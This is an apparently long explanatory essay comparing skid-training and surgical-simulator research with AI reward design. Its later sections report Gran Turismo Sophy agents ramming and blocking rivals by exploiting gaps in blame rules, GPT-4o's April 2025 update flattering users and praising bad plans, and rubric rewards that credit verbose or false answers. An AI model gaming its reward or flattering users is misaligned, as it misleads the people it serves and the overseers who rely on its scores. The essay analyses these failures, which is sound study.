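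A Swedish experiment makes the second possibility plausible. Researchers randomly divided 53 learners into two groups and gave each a 30-minute session in a car fitted with equipment that simulates a slippery road. One group practised braking and swerving to become as good at it as possible. The other learnt that their ability to brake and swerve in an emergency might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, the group that had practised for skill rated their skill higher, but the two groups performed equally well. The choice of exercise can therefore change what learners believe about their skill without changing the skill. We can't conclude much about a full course from such a short session, though, and the researchers didn't measure accidents.

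The Dutch road safety institute SWOV says in its fact sheet *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* that skid courses are too short for drivers to master the complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions a skid requires, but that the drivers think they have mastered them.

*Conflicting goals of skid training* (1996) compared the views of instructors with those of students who had just finished a course in Denmark, Finland, Norway or Sweden. Instructors considered anticipation more important than manoeuvring, while students rated the two as equally important in the courses. The difference was the same in all four countries. The paper suggests that the exercises gave students the wrong impression, because the courses made wide use of manoeuvring exercises that were supposed to teach anticipation.

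### Teaching drivers what the skid course left out

In *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010) distinguish driving skill, or how well a person can drive, from driving style, or how the person chooses to drive. Speed, following distance and phone use at the wheel are matters of style, and all are linked to collisions. Training in vehicle control mostly ignores them, which may be one reason it has not reduced collisions. Helman and colleagues mention an extreme case, a 1974 study that found licensed racing drivers had worse records on ordinary roads than other drivers. People who take up racing may already have been fond of speed, so racing may not have made them worse drivers. But their skill at handling a car evidently didn't offset whatever made their records worse.

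The obvious remedy is to teach people to avoid skids. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) evaluated a 90-minute course in Maryland that did this. Instructors used a car with a hydraulic frame that could take weight off its wheels, so that students felt it lose grip at 10 to 20 miles per hour. The instructors stressed slowing down and avoiding harsh steering and braking. Farmer and Wells randomly chose about half of 2,976 teenagers who had finished basic driver education and offered them the course free.

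Over the following years, police recorded 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days among teenagers offered the course and 8.6 among those not offered it. This comparison is weak evidence about the course itself, because only 16 per cent of those invited completed it. After adjusting for that, Farmer and Wells estimated that the course multiplied the crash rate by 1.06, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 7.59, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in crashes. In a later survey, which about a third of those contacted answered, graduates showed no sign of overconfidence. The course may have avoided the harm that Glad suspected, but the study did not detect a benefit.

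Other attempts have been similarly inconclusive. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg evaluated a Norwegian track course that matched the teaching to each learner's attitude to risk. They compared 98 learners who took it with 71 who took the ordinary track course, and found no clear difference in accidents. Confidence rose in both groups, which may have been due to the courses or just to driving experience. *Evaluation of an insight driver-training program for young drivers* found better attitudes and a better sense of risk after an Australian course, but only inferred from these that crashes would probably fall. Attitudes are another proxy, and courses don't always improve them. SWOV reports that a Dutch course improved attitudes at one training site and worsened them at the other.

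Helman and colleagues make an exception for hazard perception, the ability to notice a developing danger early. They report substantial reductions in some types of collision among new drivers after Britain added a hazard perception test to the driving theory exam in November 2002. Because hazard perception is a skill rather than a matter of style, this success suggests that earlier courses trained the wrong skill as well as neglecting drivers' choices.

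Comparisons before and after a reform need care, however. *Accidents, driving behaviour and safety attitudes among novice drivers* found that Norwegians who got their licences in 2011–2012, after a revision of driver training, had fewer crashes in their first months than those who got them in 2004. The main reason was probably that fewer young men owned a car and drove every day.

Electronic stability control, which intervenes automatically when a car starts to slide, has made skid training less relevant, according to *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (De Winter and Kovácsová, 2016). Glad's figures from the 1980s may therefore be a poor guide to the same course's effect today.

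### What a surgical simulator records

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works with long instruments through small openings in the abdomen while watching a camera picture on a screen. The flat picture makes depth hard to judge. The instruments dull the sense of touch, and they pivot where they enter the body, so the tip moves the opposite way from the hand. Trainees can practise with real instruments inside a box or on a virtual reality simulator.

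Simulators record time, the distance the instruments travel and a fixed list of errors. Våpenstad, Hofstad and colleagues, in *Lack of transfer of skills after virtual reality simulator training*, set trainees five exercises, with passing levels that included these:

| Exercise | Time | Instrument travel | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 20 s | 1.3 m | No misses; at most one injury to tissue, up to 1 mm |
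| Applying clips | 55 s | 5 m left hand, 3 m right | No dropped or badly placed clips; no blood loss |
| Lifting and grasping | 60 s | 1.5 m each hand | No misses; no tissue damage |
| Fine dissection | 100 s | 0.5 m each instrument | No torn or burned main vessels |
| Cutting a pattern | 110 s | No limit | No cutting errors |

A trainee could pass all five without having to decide which duct to cut, whether tissue was too inflamed to pull on, or when to ask a colleague for help.

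### Simulator practice that carried over

In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) tested simulator practice in a randomised trial at Yale. Sixteen surgical residents continued their normal training. Eight of them also practised an exercise in which they held a virtual object in place with one hand and applied an electrosurgery instrument to it with the other.

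Four experienced surgeons had set the standard by doing the exercise ten times each. The residents had to match it with both hands, twice in a row. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour each. Their supervisors emphasised avoiding errors and using the electrosurgery instrument sparingly, and told them that speed was not a major aim.

Each resident then removed a patient's gallbladder alongside a senior surgeon who didn't know which residents had used the simulator. Two other surgeons, who also didn't know, watched videos of the operations and noted for each minute whether any of eight defined errors occurred. Residents with simulator training averaged 1.19 errors per operation, and the others averaged 7.38. Senior surgeons had to take over six times, always from residents without simulator training. The simulator group was also 29 per cent faster, but with so few people, a difference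 of that size could easily have been due to chance.

The simulator group had extra practice, so the trial doesn't show that a simulator is better than the same number of hours spent on something else. The measure of success also left out much the same parts of the skill as the simulator did. Scoring began only after the surgeons had identified and cut the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder, and it covered technique during the rest of the dissection. Seymour and colleagues acknowledged that surgeons also need to recognise anatomy, make decisions and plan alternatives, and they did not link the errors they counted to patient harm. The trial is good evidence that skilled hand movements carry over from a simulator to an operation, but it provides almost no evidence about judgement.

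Fried, Feldman and colleagues (2004), in *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery*, studied MISTELS, a box trainer developed at McGill University. Trainees move rings between pegs, cut a circle out of gauze, tighten a loop around a foam tube, and tie two kinds of stitch. The score for each task is a cut-off time minus the time taken, minus a penalty for errors. If the cut-off were 300 seconds, someone who took 120 seconds and had 30 penalty points would score 150. Fried and colleagues divided each score by a target score based on excellent senior trainees, so that the tasks count about equally.

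A fast trainee can therefore make up for some imprecision, as in any score that adds speed and accuracy. Even so, MISTELS scores were correlated with performance in real operations. Among 19 people whom trained observers rated while they removed gallbladders, the correlation between scores and ratings was 0.81. The sample was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.92, but the relationship is still substantial. The observers rated depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, tissue handling and overall competence. This rating covers more than the box does, but Fried and colleagues present it as a measure of technical skill, which surgeons must combine with knowledge and judgement.

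They also tested whether practising one task improves another. Twenty medical students tied stitches in the box, and then half of them spent four weekly sessions practising only moving rings between pegs. The students who practised raised their scores for tying a knot with instruments inside the box by 38 points on average, compared with 7 for those who had no practice. On the other stitch, in which the student ties the knot outside the box and pushes it down, they improved no more than the students without practice. Handing a ring from one grasper to the other resembles handling a needle inside the body, so the practice seems to have helped only where the movements were similar.

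The wider evidence mostly favours simulator training. One systematic review covered 17 randomised trials and three other comparisons, half of them on gallbladder removal and half on endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the body with a flexible camera. Trainees who became proficient on a simulator made fewer errors with patients and got higher overall ratings than those without simulator training, although they did not improve on every measure. In most of the studies, trainees practised on a simulator in addition to training with patients. Only two studies compared simulation alone with patient-based training. Simulation was as good for colonoscopy but worse for sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the bowel.

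### Simulator practice that did not

By contrast, Våpenstad and colleagues found that 14 untrained participants got better ratings than 16 simulator-trained ones for depth perception, use of both hands and efficiency. The participants were medical students and newly qualified doctors with no experience of keyhole surgery, randomly assigned to simulator training or no practical training. The simulator's handles imitated the feel of tissue, and trainees practised until they met the passing levels in the table, which typically took about three hours. Everyone then removed the gallbladder from a pig's liver in a box, and two surgeons rated the videos without knowing who had trained.

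These differences only just reached statistical significance, so the harm may not be real, but there was no sign of a benefit. Våpenstad and colleagues blame the handles, which probably had unrealistic friction. Trainees in an earlier study used a similar programme with different handles and no force feedback, and they did better on real patients. If the handles were at fault, the problem was mainly contamination rather than omission, because the trainees partly learnt to work a faulty machine. Våpenstad and colleagues also mention that the training might have made people overconfident, as Glad suspected of the skid course.

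Trainees who needed fewer attempts to pass the simulator programme tended to get higher ratings on the pig's liver (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.66). The number of attempts could therefore be used to tell better trainees from worse ones, even though practising on the simulator did not make them better. An evaluator who saw only this correlation might have bought the simulator for training.

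Researchers presenting a poster to the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) described three attempts to show a benefit from training, in which trained residents got no better ratings than untrained ones. One was a randomised trial at several hospitals, one compared residents before and after their programme introduced skills training, and one tested first-year residents on pigs before and after simulator practice. The researchers suggested that they had studied too few people, started the training too late, or set the passing levels too low.

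Steigerwald, Park and colleagues (2015), in *The Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery and LapVR evaluation metrics may not correlate*, tested simulators as a measure of skill, not as training. They had 14 first-year residents do four MISTELS-type box-trainer tasks once each, then remove a gallbladder from a live pig. The box scores explained none of the variation in the surgeons' ratings of the operation. Scores on a virtual reality simulator were not significantly related to the ratings either.

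This result may differ from the correlation of 0.81 that Fried and colleagues found because their group ranged from beginners to experts. If novices' scores varied only a third as much as those of a mixed group, and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.81 would shrink to about 0.42. With 14 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so Steigerwald and colleagues could easily have missed a correlation of 0.42. The wartime studies of combat pilots had the same difficulty. A box-trainer score may separate novices from experts well and still be useless for choosing among novices, which is the use that Steigerwald and colleagues warn against.

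### Why simulators did better than skid courses

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measured success. They mostly judged skid courses by accidents, which reflect everything a driver does, and surgical simulators by trainees' technique in the operating room. Advanced driving courses would also look better if they were judged by technique. Farmer and Wells cite a review of eight studies of such courses, which concluded that they improved vehicle handling but not crash rates. None of the surgical trials described here counted how many patients the trainees injured once they were operating alone.

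The jobs also differ. A new driver decides alone how fast to go and whether to set out, so confidence can directly increase risk. A resident does an operation that somebody else has chosen, next to a senior surgeon who supplies much of the judgement the resident lacks and can take the instruments away. Simulator training can leave out judgement fairly safely while that supervision lasts, but once it ends, the surgeon's position is more like the driver's.

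The amount of practice probably matters as well. The Yale residents kept going until they matched experienced surgeons, while a skid course usually ends after a set time, whether or not the learner can control a skid. But Våpenstad's trainees also had to reach a fixed standard. Practising to a high standard helps only if the exercise is enough like the job, which can't be judged from a simulator score alone. These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies varied supervision, practice time and realism separately, so we can only guess how much each one matters.

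### The DRIVER trial

A trial now under way in Pennsylvania could show more directly what happens when a driving test leaves out part of the skill. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025), in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, describe the plan for the trial, which they call DRIVER. They are randomly assigning learners aged 16 and 17 to three groups of about 333:

- six hours of lessons on the road with a professional instructor
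- about two hours of online training in anticipating hazards and keeping attention on the road
- about two hours of online teaching about vehicle maintenance, seat belts and child seats, which serves as the comparison.

The two main outcomes are whether learners pass the state driving test at the first attempt and how often they brake hard per 100 miles in their first two months with a licence, as recorded by a phone app. Walshe and colleagues predict that the hazard training will reduce crash risk more than the road lessons, but that the lessons will raise the pass rate more because they directly train the limited set of procedures the test measures. If they are right, anyone who compared the courses by pass rate would pick the one that is less effective at reducing crash risk.

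That would be unusually clear evidence, because most comparisons in this field lack either random assignment or a record of how much people drive. The last American trial that randomly assigned teenagers to driver training, in DeKalb County, Georgia, ended in a long dispute over differences in how much the teenagers drove. Trained teenagers had fewer crashes per licensed driver in their first six months. But they also got their licences sooner, and later analyses that accounted for this and counted everyone assigned to training found that they were more likely to crash.

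DRIVER will record mileage, but a rate per mile leaves out any harm from training that gets teenagers onto the road earlier or encourages them to drive more. Hard braking is also only a proxy for crashes, since a driver may brake hard less often either by spotting hazards early or by failing to brake at all. The trial will collect self-reported crashes as a check, but it was designed to detect a 20 per cent fall in hard braking and may be too small to settle the effect on crashes. It doesn't include a skid course, and the two types of training differ in length and format as well as content. Walshe and colleagues began enrolling learners in August 2024 and expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2027.

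## What happens when an artificial agent's reward leaves out a matter of judgement?

A trainee surgeon who has practised only hand movements operates beside a senior surgeon who can supply the missing judgement. An agent that learns a task from scratch has no such supervisor, so any judgement has to come from its reward, the situations it trains in, or the people who choose which version to use. Sony and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of training that went wrong on a matter of judgement. Sony's racing agent pushed rival cars out of the way, and OpenAI's chatbot flattered its users.

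### The parts of Sophy's reward

The research company Sony AI built an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to race against the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. Ten times a second, the agent chose how to steer and whether to accelerate or brake. It learnt by trial and error, without copying human drivers.

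Speed was the easy part of training Sophy. Within a day or two it could lap an empty track faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the comparison data, and after at least nine more days it was faster than all of them. For racing against others, the reward was a weighted sum of eight parts, and the developers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Part | What it rewarded or penalised |
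|---|---|
| Course progress | Distance gained along the track, but nothing while off the course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, with a larger penalty at higher speeds |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a direction other than the one they pointed in (not used at Sarthe, the fastest track) |
| Passing bonus | Ground gained on nearby opponents, minus ground lost to them |
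| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for touching another car, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end penalty | Hitting a car in front, multiplied by the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | At Sarthe only, an extra fixed amount for collisions that were probably the agent's fault |

The developers added some of these parts to fix earlier omissions. When they rewarded progress alone, an agent behind a fast car learnt to follow it, because that earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. They therefore added the passing bonus. They also took reward away when an opponent gained ground, since otherwise the agent could have dropped back and passed the same car repeatedly.

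### Contact without blame

Racing drivers also have to show good sportsmanship. A little accidental contact is acceptable, but drivers can get a penalty for causing a collision, and the rules don't define exactly which contact deserves one. Human judges called stewards watch replays and decide, considering context such as what the contact did to the cars involved.

The game recorded when two cars touched, but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how Sophy's developers tried to assign blame. They considered training a program to do it from past collisions, but had too few examples that people had already judged. They then wrote their own rules, based on those few examples and conversations with stewards. With every version, the agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalized. Wurman and colleagues report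 that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agents seemed to stewards and test drivers.

One of the referees for *Nature* thought the developers were making too much of sportsmanship. According to the *Peer Review File*, the referee saw it as simply a ban on certain collisions and suggested cutting the paragraphs about it. That is a fair description of the final reward, but the hard part was deciding which collisions to ban. The referee's description also leaves out unfair blocking. None of the reward's eight parts penalises an agent for blocking an opponent without touching, and the passing term gives the agent a reason to do so.

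### The test a week before the race

Sony had arranged for Sophy to race four of the world's best players on 2 July 2021. Just over a week earlier, the developers tested their latest agents against skilled players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agents crashed into opponents to get them out of the way and blocked them too aggressively. The developers heard that the organisers would disqualify such agents from the event.

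The developers had already seen the opposite fault in early agents, which lost reward for any collision and sometimes braked when an opponent came near. To show the effect more clearly, they trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

An example with invented numbers shows why a middle course was hard to find. Suppose a successful pass is worth 10 points of reward. A fair attempt always succeeds but leads to contact one time in five, and the agent is to blame for a quarter of those contacts. The agent can also shove the other car aside in a way that the rule for assigning blame does not detect. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

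| Penalty | Fair pass | Unrecognised shove | Staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for any contact | −2 | −50 | 0 |
| 60 for contact that the rule blames on the agent | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 for any contact, plus 60 if the rule blames the agent | 5.4 | 2 | 0 |

If any contact brings a heavy penalty, the agent earns the highest reward by staying behind, but if only blameworthy contact is penalised, it does so by exploiting the gap in the rule. Combining a small penalty for all contact with a large one for clear offences makes a fair pass the best choice when one is available. When none is, shoving past still earns a higher reward than staying behind, so the combination discourages bad driving but doesn't rule it out.

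Sony AI adopted a combination of this kind in the last week. The small penalty for any collision closed the loopholes, and the other two penalties applied to the clearest cases. The developers then trained a new batch of agents and tested them to find the best.

Sony AI credits better driving skill and better training opponents for the fact that a penalty for any contact no longer made the agents timid. An agent that can drive close to others without touching them gives up less by avoiding contact. In the top row of the table, halving the chance of contact on a fair pass would raise the pass's value from −2 to 4, and the agent would start to overtake.

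### What the agent practised against

The developers could not rely on racing Sophy against copies of itself. Human players may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that had never encountered such early braking would run into the back of them.

An agent's behaviour depended on the opponents it trained against as well as on its reward. To measure the opponents' effect, the developers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the version of Sophy that competed in October. Agents that had trained only against the game's own computer drivers caused many collisions. Those that had trained against aggressive agents learnt to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive. Those that had trained against a mixture of the game's drivers and well-behaved agents did best at both avoiding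 collisions and competing.

The developers also relied on people to choose the final agent. They saved thousands of policies during training and narrowed them down with automatic measures of lap time, collisions and racing skill. A committee then looked at rankings and videos, and test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced the finalists and reported on their behaviour. This let the developers use overall judgements that they couldn't turn into a reward. Training never rewarded an agent directly for pleasing the test drivers, so the drivers' opinions stayed fairly independent of the score. They weren't a perfect held-out measure, because the developers also changed the reward in response to them.

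### The July and October races

The human team won in July by 86 points to 70. Sony AI counts two collision infractions and one warning against its agents, and one infraction against the humans. The developers then enlarged the agent's neural network, improved its training and opponents, and made small changes to the reward. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won by 104 to 52.

Sophy's conduct did not improve as clearly as its results. At Sarthe in October, the stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans got one penalty and two warnings. These are small numbers from a few races. The developers were worried about Sophy's crowded start at Sarthe, so they used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Its leading car still collided with a human driver, slid off and dropped to last place before recovering to win. The penalties in Sophy's reward evidently did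 some good, because when the developers removed parts of them in later experiments, test drivers and stewards judged the resulting agents much too unsportsmanlike.

Christian Gerdes, who refereed the original paper, pointed out that Sophy was so much faster than the humans on two of the three tracks that it could get in front and stay there. A driver who is pulling away has few chances to be unfair, so a race between equally fast drivers would be a harder test of sportsmanship.

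Later work has made it easier to write rewards, but not necessarily to define fairness. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes a system in which language models write the reward from a short instruction, such as to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions. The resulting agents can compete with Sophy. But avoiding collisions is easier to define than driving fairly. The baseline version of Sophy in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) still combined a complicated penalty intended to determine fault with a constant penalty for any contact.

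### Thumbs as a reward for GPT-4o

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. An update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too much. Willison (2025) relays an example in which a user proposed a business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

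OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, so the addition looked sensible, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

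Adding a reward signal can weaken an older one, even if the older one is unchanged. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. At a third, both get 0.7. Above a third, the flattering answer gets the higher total, although it still scores 0.2 lower on the main signal. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

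There were probably other causes besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added newer training data, and OpenAI thought changes that had each looked beneficial might have done harm together. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the model had launched with a system message (standing instructions given before a conversation) that had unintended effects.

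It is also unclear how strongly people prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often the user was right and deserved agreement. The margin was more worrying, at 23.4 points, when users of the Chatbot Arena website made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For such claims in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries, people preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

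In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) cites a possible explanation from the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a request and rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work this way, and agreeing with users is one way to get a good rating from them. However, none of the three datasets contains these ratings, so they give only indirect evidence about the April update.

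### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small share of real users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one. Nearly all the results looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

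The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings from users partly repeated the training score. A held-out measure would have had to track something else, such as whether the model corrected a user who was wrong.

OpenAI had expert testers talk to each new model and judge whether it behaved well, which it informally called a vibe check. Some of them felt that this model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though evaluations were good and users had reacted favourably. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

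The Decoder's account, based on reporting by the *New York Times*, is more critical of OpenAI. It reports that the candidate model won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. If the newspaper is right, people at OpenAI had identified what the score left out, and the company relied on the score despite their warning.

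Lambert doubts that OpenAI wanted a flattering model. He blames a common habit of researchers and engineers, who trust measurements over a gut feeling, especially when they have so many that they seem to cover everything.

### The rollback and OpenAI's new launch rules

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

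OpenAI then announced changes to how it approves a model:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the opinions of people who try the model by hand.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.
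- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block a launch because of qualitative evidence matters most here, because it covers problems that nobody has yet learnt to score. Its value depends on whether managers will delay a popular model because a few testers dislike it.

### Sycophancy in later models

When training GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, OpenAI scored each answer for sycophancy and used that score as part of the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it, both on a fixed set of messages. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

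The figures from real users are the better evidence because the model could not have trained on those conversations, but they depend on how OpenAI recognises sycophancy. If the same definition guided both the training reward and the later measurement, both would miss any kind of flattery the definition left out.

Later that month, OpenAI added small touches such as "Good question" to GPT-5's responses and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company had not explained how such praise differs from flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. They also found that written scoring criteria for qualities such as supportiveness can reward agreement.

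Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that newer models can resist one form of pressure but yield to another. Parikh asked 106 models about choices where either answer was reasonable, such as what to call a cat. Many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the question was neutral. But adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question alone, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often under the first wording and 48 points more often under the second.

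A test that always used the first wording would therefore make many recent models appear to no longer have the problem. Parikh can't tell whether developers had trained the models against such questions, and agreeing about a cat's name is harmless. But *SyPS* (2026) also reports that wording matters. Some models were consistently affirming, while others became more affirming when users sought validation or applied emotional pressure.

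Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a more serious failure, in which models do not challenge a claim that needs correcting. They tested 14 models on up to 3,298 messages, and the models' failure rates ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, although the users were fictional and the profiles more prominent than a real chatbot's memories might be. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, have since been superseded. Sycophancy is clearly avoidable to a large extent, but the evidence does not show that developers in general have eliminated it.

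### Hard to define, or merely unmeasured

Sony's developers knew from the start that sportsmanship mattered, but could not define it well enough to reward it. OpenAI had likewise discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already told them not to flatter users, as Fortune reported. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch. Once it decided to score sycophancy, it had a usable but incomplete measure within about three months. Sony could not develop a similar measure for blame in a collision, so it kept asking people to judge it.

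The two companies also gave their testers different amounts of influence. Sony's test drivers said the agents were unfit to race, and the developers changed the agents. OpenAI's testers had a vaguer complaint, which conflicted with many favourable numbers.

It helped Sony that the people who suffered from the omission noticed it. A player Sophy pushes off the track knows it at once, but someone whose bad plan ChatGPT praises may be delighted, at least for a while, and press the thumbs-up button. Feedback from the people an agent deals with is therefore a better check on rudeness than on flattery. To detect flattery, an evaluator must either know whether the user was right or find out later how the plan turned out.

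## Does a longer list of criteria solve the problem?

OpenAI could add a score for flattery once it had noticed that its reward did not measure it. Developers can also try to prevent such gaps by using a detailed rubric as the reward, which is now common for tasks such as medical advice and science explanations.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatically checked answer as a rubric with only one criterion. Adding criteria can make the reward cover more of the skill, but rubrics mostly list things to include, so a model can satisfy more of them just by writing more.

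### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training with a rubric usually works like this:

1. A person or, more often, a language model writes a rubric for each training question. In RubricHub, a collection that several research groups have used, medical rubrics have about 30 criteria on average.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question, often 8 or 16.
3. Another language model, the grader, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
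4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight.
5. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward for an answer is therefore

R = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and m is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the criterion forbids something, m is 1 when the answer avoids it.

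Suppose a patient asks about a new blood pressure tablet, and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria. Four require the answer to cover when to take the tablet, common side effects, what to do after a missed dose, and when to call a doctor, and the fifth requires it to make no false claims. A short, correct answer that covers only timing and side effects scores 3/5. A long answer that covers all four topics but wrongly advises a double dose after a missed one scores 4/5, and the dangerous advice helps earn the point for covering missed doses.

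The short answer would score higher only if the ban on false claims carried more than a third of the total weight. Adding more topics makes the problem worse. With 20 topics and one ban, all equally weighted, a correct answer that covers half the topics scores 11/21, while one that covers them all but includes a false claim scores 20/21. The ban is also all-or-nothing, so false claims after the first don't lower the score any further.

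### A rising score and falling quality

Before rubrics became popular, researchers had already measured what happens when a model is trained too much on an imperfect reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated a large model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained other models to imitate them. They then trained a language model to score well with these imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

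When they picked the best of many answers, the true score closely followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. Imitations trained on more data led to better true scores. A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), found that each tenfold increase in the number of training comparisons raises the peak by a little less than the one before.

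Rubrics can produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, each graded its answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. If GPT-4o-mini were just too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would differ, but they would still rise and fall together.

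### Grader error

A rubric reward can go wrong because the grader misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, all with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

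A panel of three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the answers. To measure grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel apply the training grader's rubrics and compared the two sets of verdicts. To look for omissions in the rubrics, they had the panel judge answers with and without the rubric.

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had begun to credit since their last check, 25 training steps earlier. In medicine, all three panel judges rejected 39 per cent of this new credit early in training and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63 to 75 per cent. But when the weak grader assessed the untrained model's medical answers, only about 10 per cent of its verdicts were wrong passes. An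 error rate measured before training can therefore greatly understate how much of the later improvement will be false.

The weak grader often passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. It also gave credit for claims the answer never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about one seventh as often. The panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of the strong grader's new credit in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

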